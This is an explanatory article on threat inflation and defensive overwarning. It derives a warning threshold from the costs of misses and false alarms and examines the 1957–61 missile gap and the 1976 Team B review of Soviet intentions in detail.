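# Threat inflation and defensive overwarning: telling interested alarms from fearful ones

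## What threat inflation and defensive overwarning are

Threat inflation and defensive overwarning are two ways a warning can be stronger than the evidence for it. In threat inflation, a person or organisation creates more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify, for the sake of money, votes or policy. In defensive overwarning, the warner speaks up at a lower probability of danger than the audience would want, for fear of being blamed for a disaster that came without warning. Political scientists use "threat inflation" mainly for American arguments about foreign enemies, such as the "missile gap" of the late 1950s or the Team B review of Soviet intentions in 1976. Health officials who prepare for a pandemic that stays mild, and AI companies that warn about their own products, face similar suspicions.

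Threat inflation and defensive overwarning look much alike from outside, since in both cases someone raises an alarm and then, often, nothing happens. But they call for different responses. A listener who suspects threat inflation has reason to doubt the warner's claims, while one who suspects defensive overwarning may accept every claim and still think the danger did not justify an alarm.

Later writers have drawn on the definition in Thrall and Cramer (2009), *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays about the United States after the September 11 attacks. They call threat inflation an effort by elites to stir up alarm that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". "Effort" suggests purpose, but the definition does not specify a motive, and the essays include both psychological and domestic political explanations. Adding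 a motive narrows the term by separating a politician who wants votes from an official who has misread the evidence. It also means that critics must show intent, which they often allege without proof.

The definition's weak point is its benchmark, because someone has to say what a disinterested analysis would conclude, and few people who study a danger closely have no stake in it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that argues for a smaller American military role abroad, published an essay on threat inflation that calls the United States "arguably both the safest nation in the world and among the most fearful". A reader who wants a larger military role will set the benchmark differently.

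Later events are a poor test of whether a warning was inflated. Stigler (2016) argued in *The Danger of False Peril* that President Kennedy's alarm over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 was misplaced, because the Soviet arsenal later grew from 3,322 warheads to about 45,000 and the United States survived. That is some evidence that the country could have tolerated the missiles, but weak evidence about the odds of war, because a 30% danger passes without disaster 70% of the time. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts, which removes the evidence that it was right. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that if anyone in an intelligence agency had held usable information about the September 11 plot, the attacks would not have occurred. The better benchmark is usually the evidence people held at the time, above all what the warner privately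 believed.

### The warning threshold

A warner can go wrong by a miss, which is a disaster nobody warned of, or by a false alarm, which is a warning that no disaster followed. Suppose a false alarm costs C and a miss costs L, in the same units, and the warner puts the probability of the danger at p. Speaking costs C if the danger is not there, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Silence costs L if the danger is real, so its expected cost is pL. Speaking is the cheaper choice when

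pL > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and so

p > C/(C + L).

The right-hand side is the warning threshold, the probability above which a warner speaks. The formula assumes that a timely warning prevents the whole loss. If some of the damage would happen anyway, L is only the part that the warning would prevent. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss, so it falls as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. We can see this without putting a price on a war or an epidemic.

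If a false alarm does the public 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the public's threshold for a warning is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For the analyst, a false alarm brings some teasing, while a miss brings an inquiry and perhaps the end of a career. If those harms are 1 and 99, the analyst warns at a probability of 1%.

If an analyst honestly puts a danger at 4%, the public's expected loss is 0.96 from a warning and 0.36 from silence, so the public would prefer not to be warned. The analyst's expected loss is also 0.96 from a warning but 3.96 from silence, so the analyst warns. Every warning about a danger between 1% and 10% is overwarning by the public's standard, even though the analyst has not misrepresented any belief. About 96 in 100 warnings at 4% will be false alarms.

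The harm comes from leaving out the probability. Listeners who hear only an alarm, and assume the analyst shares their 10% threshold, will take the danger to be at least 10%. If the analyst says "4%", they can apply their own threshold and lose only a little time.

Threat inflation can leave the threshold for warning unchanged and exaggerate the probability or the evidence instead. An official might say the probability is 40% while believing it is 4%, present a doubtful source as a solid one, or leave out caveats. Threat inflation doesn't require an outright lie. A Cato Institute chapter on American defence politics compares it to warning a beginner on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Each story may be true, but the speaker has left out how remote the danger is in New Hampshire.

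A worst case presented without its probability is hard to classify. Lin (2012) writes that many intelligence analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how bad the harm could be, even though it is rarely the most likely outcome. The same warning can also come from fear of an inquiry or from the wish to save a weapons programme.

Escaping blame is also a benefit, so the line between interested and defensive warners can be disputed. The Cato essay counts blame avoidance among the causes of threat inflation, on the ground that officials protect themselves by warning loudly about unlikely threats. Still, an interested party, meaning a warner who stands to gain if others believe the warning, gets no contract, vote or war unless they do believe it. A defensive warner needs only to have the warning on record, which protects them from blame almost regardless of whether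 anyone acts on it.

### Who pays for a miss, and who pays for a false alarm

The 1-to-99 analyst illustrates a blame asymmetry, in which warners are blamed much more for a missed disaster than for a false alarm. Davis (2002) described the pressure on analysts in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, written for the agency's Sherman Kent Center. The paper discusses strategic warning, which means telling officials about a change in a threat early enough for them to prepare. Analysts who are too cautious, he wrote, "brook blame for failure to warn", and those who are too aggressive are criticized for "crying wolf".

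Davis's account of how the agency learns from its record suggests that analysts are penalized more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. His list of major surprises, which includes Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, consists entirely of failures to warn. He noted that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings, while failures to warn set off inquiries. One inquiry he reviewed, a 1998 commission on missile threats under Donald Rumsfeld, asked analysts to keep working through the more alarming ways a hostile state might get missiles until they could rule them out. An analyst who follows that instruction closely will write up dangers even when they are very unlikely. Davis was writing for himself, not the agency, a year after September 11,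 when attention was on missed threats.

Political leaders feel some of the same pull. Stigler observes that no president wants to explain after an attack why the government did nothing despite advance indications, whereas declining to exaggerate a threat produces only a "quiet success" that nobody celebrates.

A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues the opposite, that officials suffer more visibly for acting on a warning that proves false than for ignoring a sound one. In his account, an official who acts on a false warning personally loses political capital, damages relationships and gains a reputation for crying wolf. An official who ignores a sound warning shares the blame with predecessors and colleagues, and the institution absorbs most of it. His main example is Ukraine. American intelligence publicly predicted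 the Russian invasion of February 2022, but governments held back their heaviest sanctions until the troops had crossed the border. Nearly all his other cases are also correct warnings that governments failed to heed, so his sample omits the warnings that officials rightly ignored.

Even so, he has a point, and Davis supplies some of the support for it. In a second paper, *Strategic Warning*, Davis (2003) wrote that officials remember warnings that proved false and worry about the cost of defences that may turn out "unnecessary". He also concluded from the public record that analysts had given strategic warning before the September 11 attacks, and that officials had received and believed it but had not taken measures to match.

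The two claims mostly concern different people. An analyst only has to write the warning, but an official who acts on it commits money, troops and favours under his own name. So within one government, and over the same danger, the analyst's threshold can fall below the public's while the official's rises above it. If a miss were four times as bad for the official as a false alarm, his threshold would be 20%, and he would not act on dangers between 10% and 20% even though the public would want him to. Whether fear of blame leads to alarm therefore depends on who is afraid and what they fear being blamed for.

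The penalties for misses and false alarms also change over time. Tetlock and Mellers describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics punish intelligence agencies for a miss, the agencies lower their threshold for warning, critics punish the resulting false alarms, and the agencies raise the threshold again. Critics charged that analysts had failed to connect the dots before September 11 and, within a few years, that they had connected too many over Iraq's weapons, so by the mid-2000s false alarms carried a penalty too.

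Two imaginary forecasters illustrate how blame affects warnings. They are equally skilled at telling stable authoritarian regimes from unstable ones, but Forecaster A accepts many misses to avoid one false alarm, while Forecaster B accepts many false alarms to avoid one miss. Blame can push either of them to warn more or less often, but it cannot make them better at telling the regimes apart. Greater accuracy would let both catch more real crises with fewer false alarms, whatever their priorities.

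Suppose, with invented numbers, that A warns about 44% of unstable regimes and 5% of stable ones, while B warns about 93% and 50%. (These rates are consistent with A and B being equally skilled, if the evidence for each kind of regime follows a bell curve and the centres of the two curves are 1.5 standard deviations apart.) The likelihood ratio of a warning is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. It is nearly 9 for A (44/5) and a little under 2 for B (93/50). A warning from B should therefore hardly change a listener's estimate of the danger, though B is as able and honest as A. B's silence should change it more, because B misses only 7% of the unstable regimes.

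### Excessive warnings with neither motive

Some warnings that look excessive are justified precaution. If a miss would harm the public 999 times as much as a false alarm, the public's own threshold for a warning is a probability of 0.1%, and an analyst who warns at 1% is, if anything, late. Davis gives a Soviet nuclear attack as the standard case, which analysts studied through the Cold War because it would have been devastating, however unlikely it was. He compares the policymaker to a homeowner who buys good locks and lights without knowing when or whether a burglar will come. The comparison also shows the limits of precaution, because the homeowner must decide how much to spend on floods and fires as well, and may have to put up with ridicule from the family. Two people who agree on the probability of a disaster can therefore disagree about whether a warning was excessive because they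 weigh the harm differently.

People don't need a motive to make honest mistakes either. Where Tetlock and Mellers' two kinds of regime overlap, stable countries show signs of instability and unstable ones look calm. Forecasters will make mistakes there however much or little pressure they face, and they can choose only which kind to make.

Overconfidence is a third source, and there is good data on it. Jeffrey Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials. They came from more than forty countries and were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, a Canadian military school or a Norwegian one. Nearly three-quarters were serving military officers. Between 2015 and 2023, nineteen groups took a survey that asked each person to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was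 true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts that Friedman scored later.

Statements to which the officials gave a 90% chance were true about 58% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Friedman also gave each person a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Answering "50%" to everything would score 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250. They did have knowledge, since statements they rated likelier were true more often, but their excess certainty cancelled out its benefit to their scores.

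Friedman's second experiment is more interesting for the study of warnings. For 280 questions, he randomly gave some officials one version and others the reverse. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. Officials tended to overestimate the chance that whichever statement they were shown was true. Friedman suggests that this habit may contribute to threat inflation. The habit isn't specific to bad news, since it should also raise estimates that a truce will hold. But security agencies mostly ask whether a danger exists, so it raises their estimates of danger.

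Friedman cautions that these were quick survey answers, not finished intelligence reports. An earlier study he cites, by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. The bias can also be reduced. Randomly chosen participants who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest. *The Damocles Delusion*, an experimental study, identifies another source of unintended alarm. In its surveys in China and the United States, a sense of power led people to see greater threats, apparently through intuitive thinking.

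The Cato chapter on defence politics argues that scholars blame misperception too often, because doing so flatters them as the people who can correct it, because the cures offend no powerful organisation, and because dishonesty is hard to observe. It argues instead that leaders mislead the public on purpose, and that this is easier because the benefits of an ambitious defence policy go to a few organisations while the costs are spread thinly over all taxpayers. This is a good explanation of why someone would want to inflate a threat, but it cannot establish that a given official did so, and Friedman's officials were too certain even without such an incentive.

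### Four questions for each case

Since an excessive warning has at least five possible sources, a charge of bad faith needs particulars. Four questions draw them out.

A warning may bring the warner a budget, an election win or a war they already wanted. It may also lead to regulatory capture, in which firms get rules shaped to favour them instead of restraining them. Sometimes the warner loses by speaking. A claim that would hurt its maker if others believed it is a statement against interest, and it deserves more weight for that reason.

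Who fears blame depends on the job and on the most recent scandal, and the same person can both fear blame and expect a gain.

An analyst can establish what was known by comparing what warners said in public with what they or their colleagues judged in private. For American cases the best record is often a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed written judgment of all the US intelligence agencies on a question. An agency that disagrees can record a dissent, usually in a footnote, which proves that somebody had the doubt in time.

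One test of a warning is how it responds to new evidence. Someone whose warnings follow the probability of a threat will tone them down when the evidence weakens. According to the Cato chapter, organisations with a stake in the threat can be expected to do the reverse, and perhaps to warn more loudly as it fades and their budgets come into question. But a warning that persists despite weaker evidence could come from either self-interest or fear, because an official who fears blame also has reason to keep it in force. The official would look worst if the disaster happened just after the warning was withdrawn.

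## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The "missile gap" was the belief, widespread in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than America did. An ICBM carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour, and nobody then had a defence against one. The United States relied mainly on bombers to strike back. If a few hundred Soviet missiles could destroy the bombers on the ground, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might attack without fear of retaliation, or use the threat of an attack to get his way. American analysts thought the danger would be greatest in mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs on launchers at that time.

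The CIA has since released many of the secret estimates, including their dissents, so readers can compare each agency's predictions with what the Soviets had and what the agency stood to gain.

### From Sputnik to September 1961

An earlier scare over bombers preceded the missile gap. At an air show in July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bison heavy bombers. Air Force intelligence officers guessed that the Soviets must have built about twice as many, and by 1956 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA booklet on the missile gap, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how this "bomber gap" ended. CIA economists studied photographs of Bisons and noticed that the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25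 to 29. The factory was evidently building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and so was producing about half as many. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali explained the air show count by saying that the Soviets flew the same planes past in a long loop. Kaplan treats that as an unconfirmed theory.

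By then the agencies were worrying about Soviet missiles. The Soviets announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence officers more or less replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" in their estimate and kept the figure of 500. The figure carried over because they had arrived at it partly by working out how many weapons the Soviets would need to hit their American targets.

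The most alarming estimate came in December 1957, when the agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In a secret review of November 1968, Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had worked on the estimates, called it the greatest overestimate of the period. His review survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

The Soviets could not field 500 missiles without testing the design many times, and the tests came slowly. In August 1959 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, convened a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter, reports that the panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test launches by that summer and learned of only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace and would deploy no more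 than 400 to 500 ICBMs, possibly by late 1962. In two years the forecast number had hardly changed, but the forecast date had slipped by eighteen months or more.

The Hyland panel's view shaped the most disputed document of the period, the United States Intelligence Board's National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (NIE 11-8-59), which the heads of the agencies approved in February 1960. The Board had no Soviet plans to work from, so it reasoned from what the Soviets would need. With 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the Soviets could be almost sure of severely damaging the American bomber bases, but they could get that many only through a crash programme, and the Board saw no sign of one. It judged that the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if they expected one, and put that force at 140 to 200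 missiles on launchers in mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter add that the low end matched the output of one factory and the high end that of two.

In June 1961 the agencies cut the mid-1961 figure to between 50 and 100. On 21 September they put current Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and expected little growth in the months ahead. Even that was too high, since analysts who later reviewed the whole Soviet programme counted 4 launchers in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by the former Senate intelligence staff member Greg Thielmann, gives only two Soviet ICBMs in place at the end of 1960, where Parkinson and Potter have four that summer, but that difference is small next to an error of well over a hundred. Thielmann notes that the United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959 and never had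 fewer in place than the Soviets did.

### What each service expected, and what it stood to gain

Within NIE 11-8-59 the agencies disagreed in a pattern that looks, at first, like a guide to their budgets.

| Agency | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1963 | Heavy bombers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 185 | 640 | 200 |
| State Department and Joint Staff | towards 200 | 350–450 | 130 |
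| Navy | about 140 | 350–450 | 130 |
| Army | about 140 | 350–450 | 75 |
| Estimate as approved | 140–200 | 350–450 | 130 |

The Air Force owned America's bombers and was building its ICBMs. Kaplan explains that a large Soviet missile force strengthened the case for both, because more Soviet missiles meant more targets for American ones, and the Air Force would need more bombers if the Soviets were going to destroy many of them on the ground. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. The Army had no long-range nuclear weapons of its own, so it gained from a small Soviet threat. The Navy's interest was less clear, because it was developing Polaris, a submarine missile, and fear for bombers on the ground was a good reason to buy missiles that the Soviets could not find. But Kaplan writes that many naval officers still disliked nuclear weapons after losing an earlier budget fight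 to the Air Force.

The heavy-bomber figures fit the budget explanation best. The three services' estimates of the Soviet force for mid-1960 were close, with the Air Force matching the approved estimate of 135 and the Army at 125. For mid-1964, the Air Force expected 200 bombers, the approved estimate was 120 and the Army expected 75. All the agencies shared the same evidence, yet the Air Force expected the Soviet force to grow by about half and the Army expected it to shrink by two-fifths.

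The budget explanation is harder to support for the missile estimates of mid-1961, however. The Air Force figure of 185 was within the range everyone accepted. The State Department, which bought no missiles, also leaned towards the high end because its analysts believed the Soviets would consider the extra effort worthwhile. Every member of the United States Intelligence Board, including the Air Force's, thought a force of more than 200 unlikely.

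Where the Air Force did dissent, its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, gave reasons. He doubted that the Soviets would be content with deterrence. He argued that they would aim for "decisive military superiority" because they would know that their own calculations might be wrong and that the West might strike first. He also credited the Soviet missile with better accuracy, reliability and explosive power than the majority did, so he considered 185 of them a greater threat. An honest officer could hold this view, even if one disagrees with it.

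The Strategic Air Command, which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers, is harder to judge charitably. Kaplan describes briefings in which its intelligence officers, Walsh and George Keegan among them, showed photographs of barn silos and medieval monasteries where the Soviets might be hiding ICBMs. Keegan had trained in a small advisory group whose job was to think up horrifying things the Russians might be doing and then look for evidence of them. Even Air Force headquarters would not go as far as he did. Yet Kaplan says Keegan fully believed in the technique. A service can get inflated estimates from sincere people if it trains and promotes those who look only for bad news.

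### Why every agency was too high

Stoertz blamed the shared error mainly on a lack of evidence. Americans could follow Soviet test launches closely, but they could not see inside the factories or watch most of the territory where launchers might stand, and they had little experience of building ICBMs themselves. They therefore concluded that finding no sign of deployment did not prove there was none. Khrushchev made things worse by boasting in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, which CIA papers that year accepted as fact. Thielmann reports that Khrushchev later told his son the number of missiles mattered less than that "Americans believed in our power".

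Planners also wanted numbers even when the analysts had little basis for them. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who headed the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a note to help Dulles brief Congress. Kent wrote that his analysts had fairly firm evidence on testing, but that their evidence on production and deployment was so poor that they would rather have given no figures. They gave them because the Soviet ICBM was the one threat the country could not answer, and so "we feel that we do not have the option". The note remained an unpublished draft. Nothing in it suggests that analysts raised their figures to protect themselves, but it does explain how a guess came to look like a measurement. The range of 140 to 200 looked like a margin of error, and no agency dissented below it, though the true figure was 4. The overconfident officials in Friedman's surveys made the same kind of mistake.

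The analysts were right that missing evidence did not prove there were no missiles, but it should still have lowered their estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searchers would fail to find a single launch site 30% of the time if the Soviet programme were large, and 95% of the time if it were tiny. An analyst who starts out 80% sure of a large programme should drop to about 56% after the search finds nothing. (The probability of a large programme and a failed search is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, the probability of a tiny programme and a failed search is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and 0.24 is 56% of the total.) A large programme is still more likely than not, but 56% confidence does not justify a range that starts at 140.

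*Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, describes a working group that met in February 1960 to review the Air Force's evidence for Soviet launch sites. Its members came from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and NSA. In April they reported that the only operational ICBM site was Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan, and their Army chairman told Dulles so. The Air Force had kept its list of suspected sites to itself until Colonel Earl McFarland, an Air Force officer who headed the parent committee, demanded it in writing.

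According to Parkinson and Potter, the group confirmed one of about 95 suspected sites and classed none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined. It rated the rest doubtful or ruled them out. One of the four possible sites, Plesetsk in northern Russia, turned out to be a base for the first Soviet ICBM, so the group was right to leave the question open.

Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, saw a stronger objection to the high figures. Based on what American contractors told him, he estimated that the Soviets would need many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, to deploy 500 missiles on the projected dates. The U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, had not photographed the whole country, which could explain the missing launch sites but not the absence of so many workers. Even so, the agencies kept their estimate largely unchanged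 until after the presidential election of November 1960. Stoertz writes that since 1957 the estimators had meant to adjust their figures gradually.

Better photographs settled the matter. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile bases, including Plesetsk, and the flights over the Soviet Union stopped. That August a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the country than all the U-2 flights had, according to Bird and Bird. Over the following year analysts examined one suspected site after another and found either no missile base or one in the early stages of construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, also said that the gap was Khrushchev's hoax. Analysts could not rely on his word alone, since he might have been a double agent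 or simply wrong, but it agreed with the photographs.

Analysts could then see what had misled them. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, flew well and launched Soviet satellites, but it was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed huge support facilities and ran on fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. According to Stoertz's review, the Soviets decided in 1958 to build a few and keep working on a better model. The agencies had taken continued testing of the SS-6 as the best evidence that the Soviets would deploy it widely. They had misjudged what Soviet leaders intended, which photographs of a test range could not show.

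### The gap in politics

The public learned of the gap through leaks, and the politicians who spread the alarm had mostly seen only part of the evidence. President Eisenhower had asked a committee under Rowan Gaither for a second opinion on early warning of an attack and on protecting civilians. The committee reported in secret in November 1957, a month after Sputnik, and warned, in Kaplan's summary, that within a few years the Soviets might be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. Newspapers soon ran the story under headlines such as "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Kaplan points out that the committee could not have known that the estimate of 500 missiles had replaced a discredited estimate of 500 bombers.

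Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, were more careful but were also misled. They repeated their calculations with 250 and 150 missiles to check that their conclusions did not depend on a figure of 500. From 1959 they received estimates only through the Air Force, and they did not know that other agencies had come to expect as few as 50. They may have been sincere, but the range they tested was too high because the Air Force, an interested party, had chosen the numbers they saw.

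Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri who hoped to be president, had been Secretary of the Air Force. In the summer of 1958 his former assistant, Thomas Lanphier, told him that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests from its own director. Lanphier now worked for Convair, which built the Atlas, America's first ICBM, and a large Soviet force would have made a big Atlas order more likely. Symington took him to see Dulles, who said that the Soviets had tested six ICBMs. McFarland looked into Lanphier's claim and found nothing to support it. Most likely, Lanphier's sources were also counting tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier replied that Convair needed at least twenty tests to make a missile reliable, so the Soviets could not have 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960 after only six. He was right that the figures conflicted, but the test count was sound and the estimate of 100 missiles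 was wrong. At the end of August Symington told Eisenhower in person that the intelligence agencies were misleading him.

Eisenhower did not believe there was a missile gap. He had asked an aide what had become of the bomber gap and learned how much of it came from assumptions about Soviet factories. But he could not explain his confidence without revealing the U-2, which Congress knew nothing about.

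Kaplan excuses the senators partly because he thinks none of them knew how far the agencies disagreed. That was no longer true by 29 January 1960, when Dulles told a joint Senate hearing, with Symington present, that Air Force intelligence expected considerably faster growth than the other agencies did, particularly after 1962. After that, a senator who had attended and quoted the Air Force's later figures was knowingly taking one side of the dispute.

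John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. He sometimes made the case carefully, as when he said that he wanted to avoid quarrels over dates and numbers, that the country could be no more certain of its security than of disaster, and that if it had to make a mistake he wanted it to "err on the side of security". That is an argument for a low warning threshold, and a listener could accept it without believing in a gap. But in October 1960 he told a television audience that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war". This time he expressed no uncertainty, although the estimates were no firmer than before.

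Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, corrects the common belief that nobody showed Kennedy the intelligence until he took office. Dulles briefed him for over two hours on 23 July 1960, and covered Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles said that was a question for the Defense Department. Day writes that CIA analysts thought the Soviets had no more than a dozen ICBMs, but that figure fits only the agencies' count of missiles already in place, which was about ten. The argument was about the years ahead. In the estimate that came out on 1 August, Dulles expected about 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, so he is very unlikely to have told Kennedy nine days earlier that the danger was imaginary.

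Historians still disagree about Kennedy's sincerity. Kaplan thinks he believed the country was behind. At the same John F. Kennedy Presidential Library discussion, the historian John Prados found that hard to reconcile with Kennedy's wish to rely less on nuclear weapons, and Naftali thought Kennedy's defence arguments in the campaign were muddled. The NSA memoirist says Kennedy merely repeated the official estimates, which is a fair account of his numbers, but he added certainty that the estimates lacked. Thielmann is more critical and says Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend, but adds that the motives of the Air Force and the Democrats are hard to establish. In February 1961, a few weeks after Kennedy took office, his administration began to back away from the claim of a gap, months before the agencies revised their estimates. On a secret White House recording, Defense Secretary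 Robert McNamara blamed the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy joked that he was a patriotic and misguided man too. The joke is weak evidence of what he believed in 1960. The public record makes it reasonable to suspect Kennedy of threat inflation, but it does not show that he intended it.

### How much was inflation and how much was error

The figures in NIE 11-8-59 allow a rough estimate of how much of the Air Force's error was its own, if the middle of the approved range stands in for disinterested analysis. For mid-1961, the Air Force's figure was 181 missiles too high and the middle of the approved range, 170, was 166 too high, so only 15 missiles of the error were particular to the Air Force. For mid-1963, the Air Force's figure was 549 too high and the middle of the range was 309 too high, a difference of 240, or 44% of the Air Force's error. The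 agencies had less evidence the further ahead they looked, which left more room for an agency's interests to affect its estimate.

The approved range is an imperfect stand-in. The Air Force had supplied much of the data and many of the assumptions the other agencies started from, especially in the bomber years, so some of the error they shared may have begun as inflation. The CIA also had a stake. Prados, who discussed the estimates with Stoertz, notes that the agency was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the armed services had regarded as their own field. Stoertz and the other CIA historians were judging their own agency's work, and their accounts are rather favorable to it.

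Later estimates of the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1963 (the true number was 91) are a better test because they show how each service responded to new evidence.

| Date of estimate | Majority, or CIA director | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |

Between the first two estimates, the working group failed to find launch sites, and the Air Force raised its figure. When satellite photographs began to come in, the Air Force lowered its figure by about a fifth, while the midpoint of the main estimate fell by more than two-fifths. The ratio of the Air Force figure to that midpoint rose from 1.6 in February 1960 to 2.4 by June 1961. The Air Force dissented again that September. An organisation that needed the threat would behave like this, but so would officers who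 sincerely believed that the Soviets wanted superiority and were good at hiding things. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them, but this does not show that any officer signed a number he disbelieved.

The Army and Navy, which also had a stake in the estimate, came closest to the truth. In August 1960 they expected the Soviets to have about 50 missiles in mid-1961. (Kaplan places these low figures in the February estimate, but they come from the August one.) Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously. The Army and Navy clearly stood to gain from a small Soviet threat, and the Navy's intelligence chief was known for underrating Soviet science, having refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. Prados says that Stoertz credited the two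 older services with a deeper and more mature view of the country's purposes. Kaplan calls that "kind of nonsense" and thinks they were protecting their budgets. He may well be right about the motive, but people who dismissed the low figures because of it rejected the best estimate available.

Fear of blame also played some part, mostly at the CIA. At the hearing in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson said the senators meant to "interrogate" Dulles about why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat. The Defense Secretary had testified a week earlier that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build, rather than what they could build. Several senators plainly suspected that the administration had made the change to get rid of the gap. Dulles left angry and ordered a larger effort to find the missiles, and Parkinson and Potter think the senators' scepticism influenced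 the next several estimates. In August 1960, Dulles's own estimate for mid-1963 stayed at about 400 missiles, while the Army and Navy halved theirs. That could be defensive overwarning, but Dulles had also just defended a lower estimate than the Senate wanted to hear, which a man concerned only with protecting himself would have avoided. Later in the 1960s the agencies underestimated Soviet missile numbers, which gave their critics an argument for the Team B review of 1976.

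The Air Force kept asking for missiles after the gap had disappeared. Kaplan says that by about March 1961 senior officials understood that any gap was in America's favour. When McNamara drew up his first defence budget, the White House wanted 600 of the new Minuteman ICBMs, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 and the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000. McNamara chose 1,000. When Kennedy asked him why, he said it was the lowest number he could get the Chiefs to accept.

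## Team B and Soviet intentions, 1976

Team B was a panel of experts from outside the CIA who reviewed the agency's secret evidence on the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1976 and wrote a rival to the official estimate. They concluded that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear superiority, thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might within ten years be strong enough to challenge the West directly. Unlike the earlier dispute over the missile gap, which was about numbers, Team B's disagreement with the agencies was about Soviet intentions.

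### The underestimates of the 1960s

After overestimating Soviet missile strength during the missile gap, the agencies underestimated the Soviet buildup that followed. Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, writes in his history *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviets had 209 ICBM launchers from 1963 to 1965 and then built quickly, reaching 1,450 in 1971. McNamara had stopped at 1,000 Minutemen. Team B's report, now public as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), traced how slowly the estimates caught up. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviets wanted as many ICBMs as the United States. They did not forecast until 1968 that the Soviets would soon have more. By 1975 they were asking whether the Soviets wanted outright superiority, but they called the question "elusive".

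American estimators also expected too few Soviet weapons aimed at Europe and Asia. Early in 1960 they thought the Soviets needed about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets built 709. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. The estimators cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, so they could not see why the Soviets would build so many shorter-range missiles. Mirror-imaging was also Team B's main criticism of the estimates.

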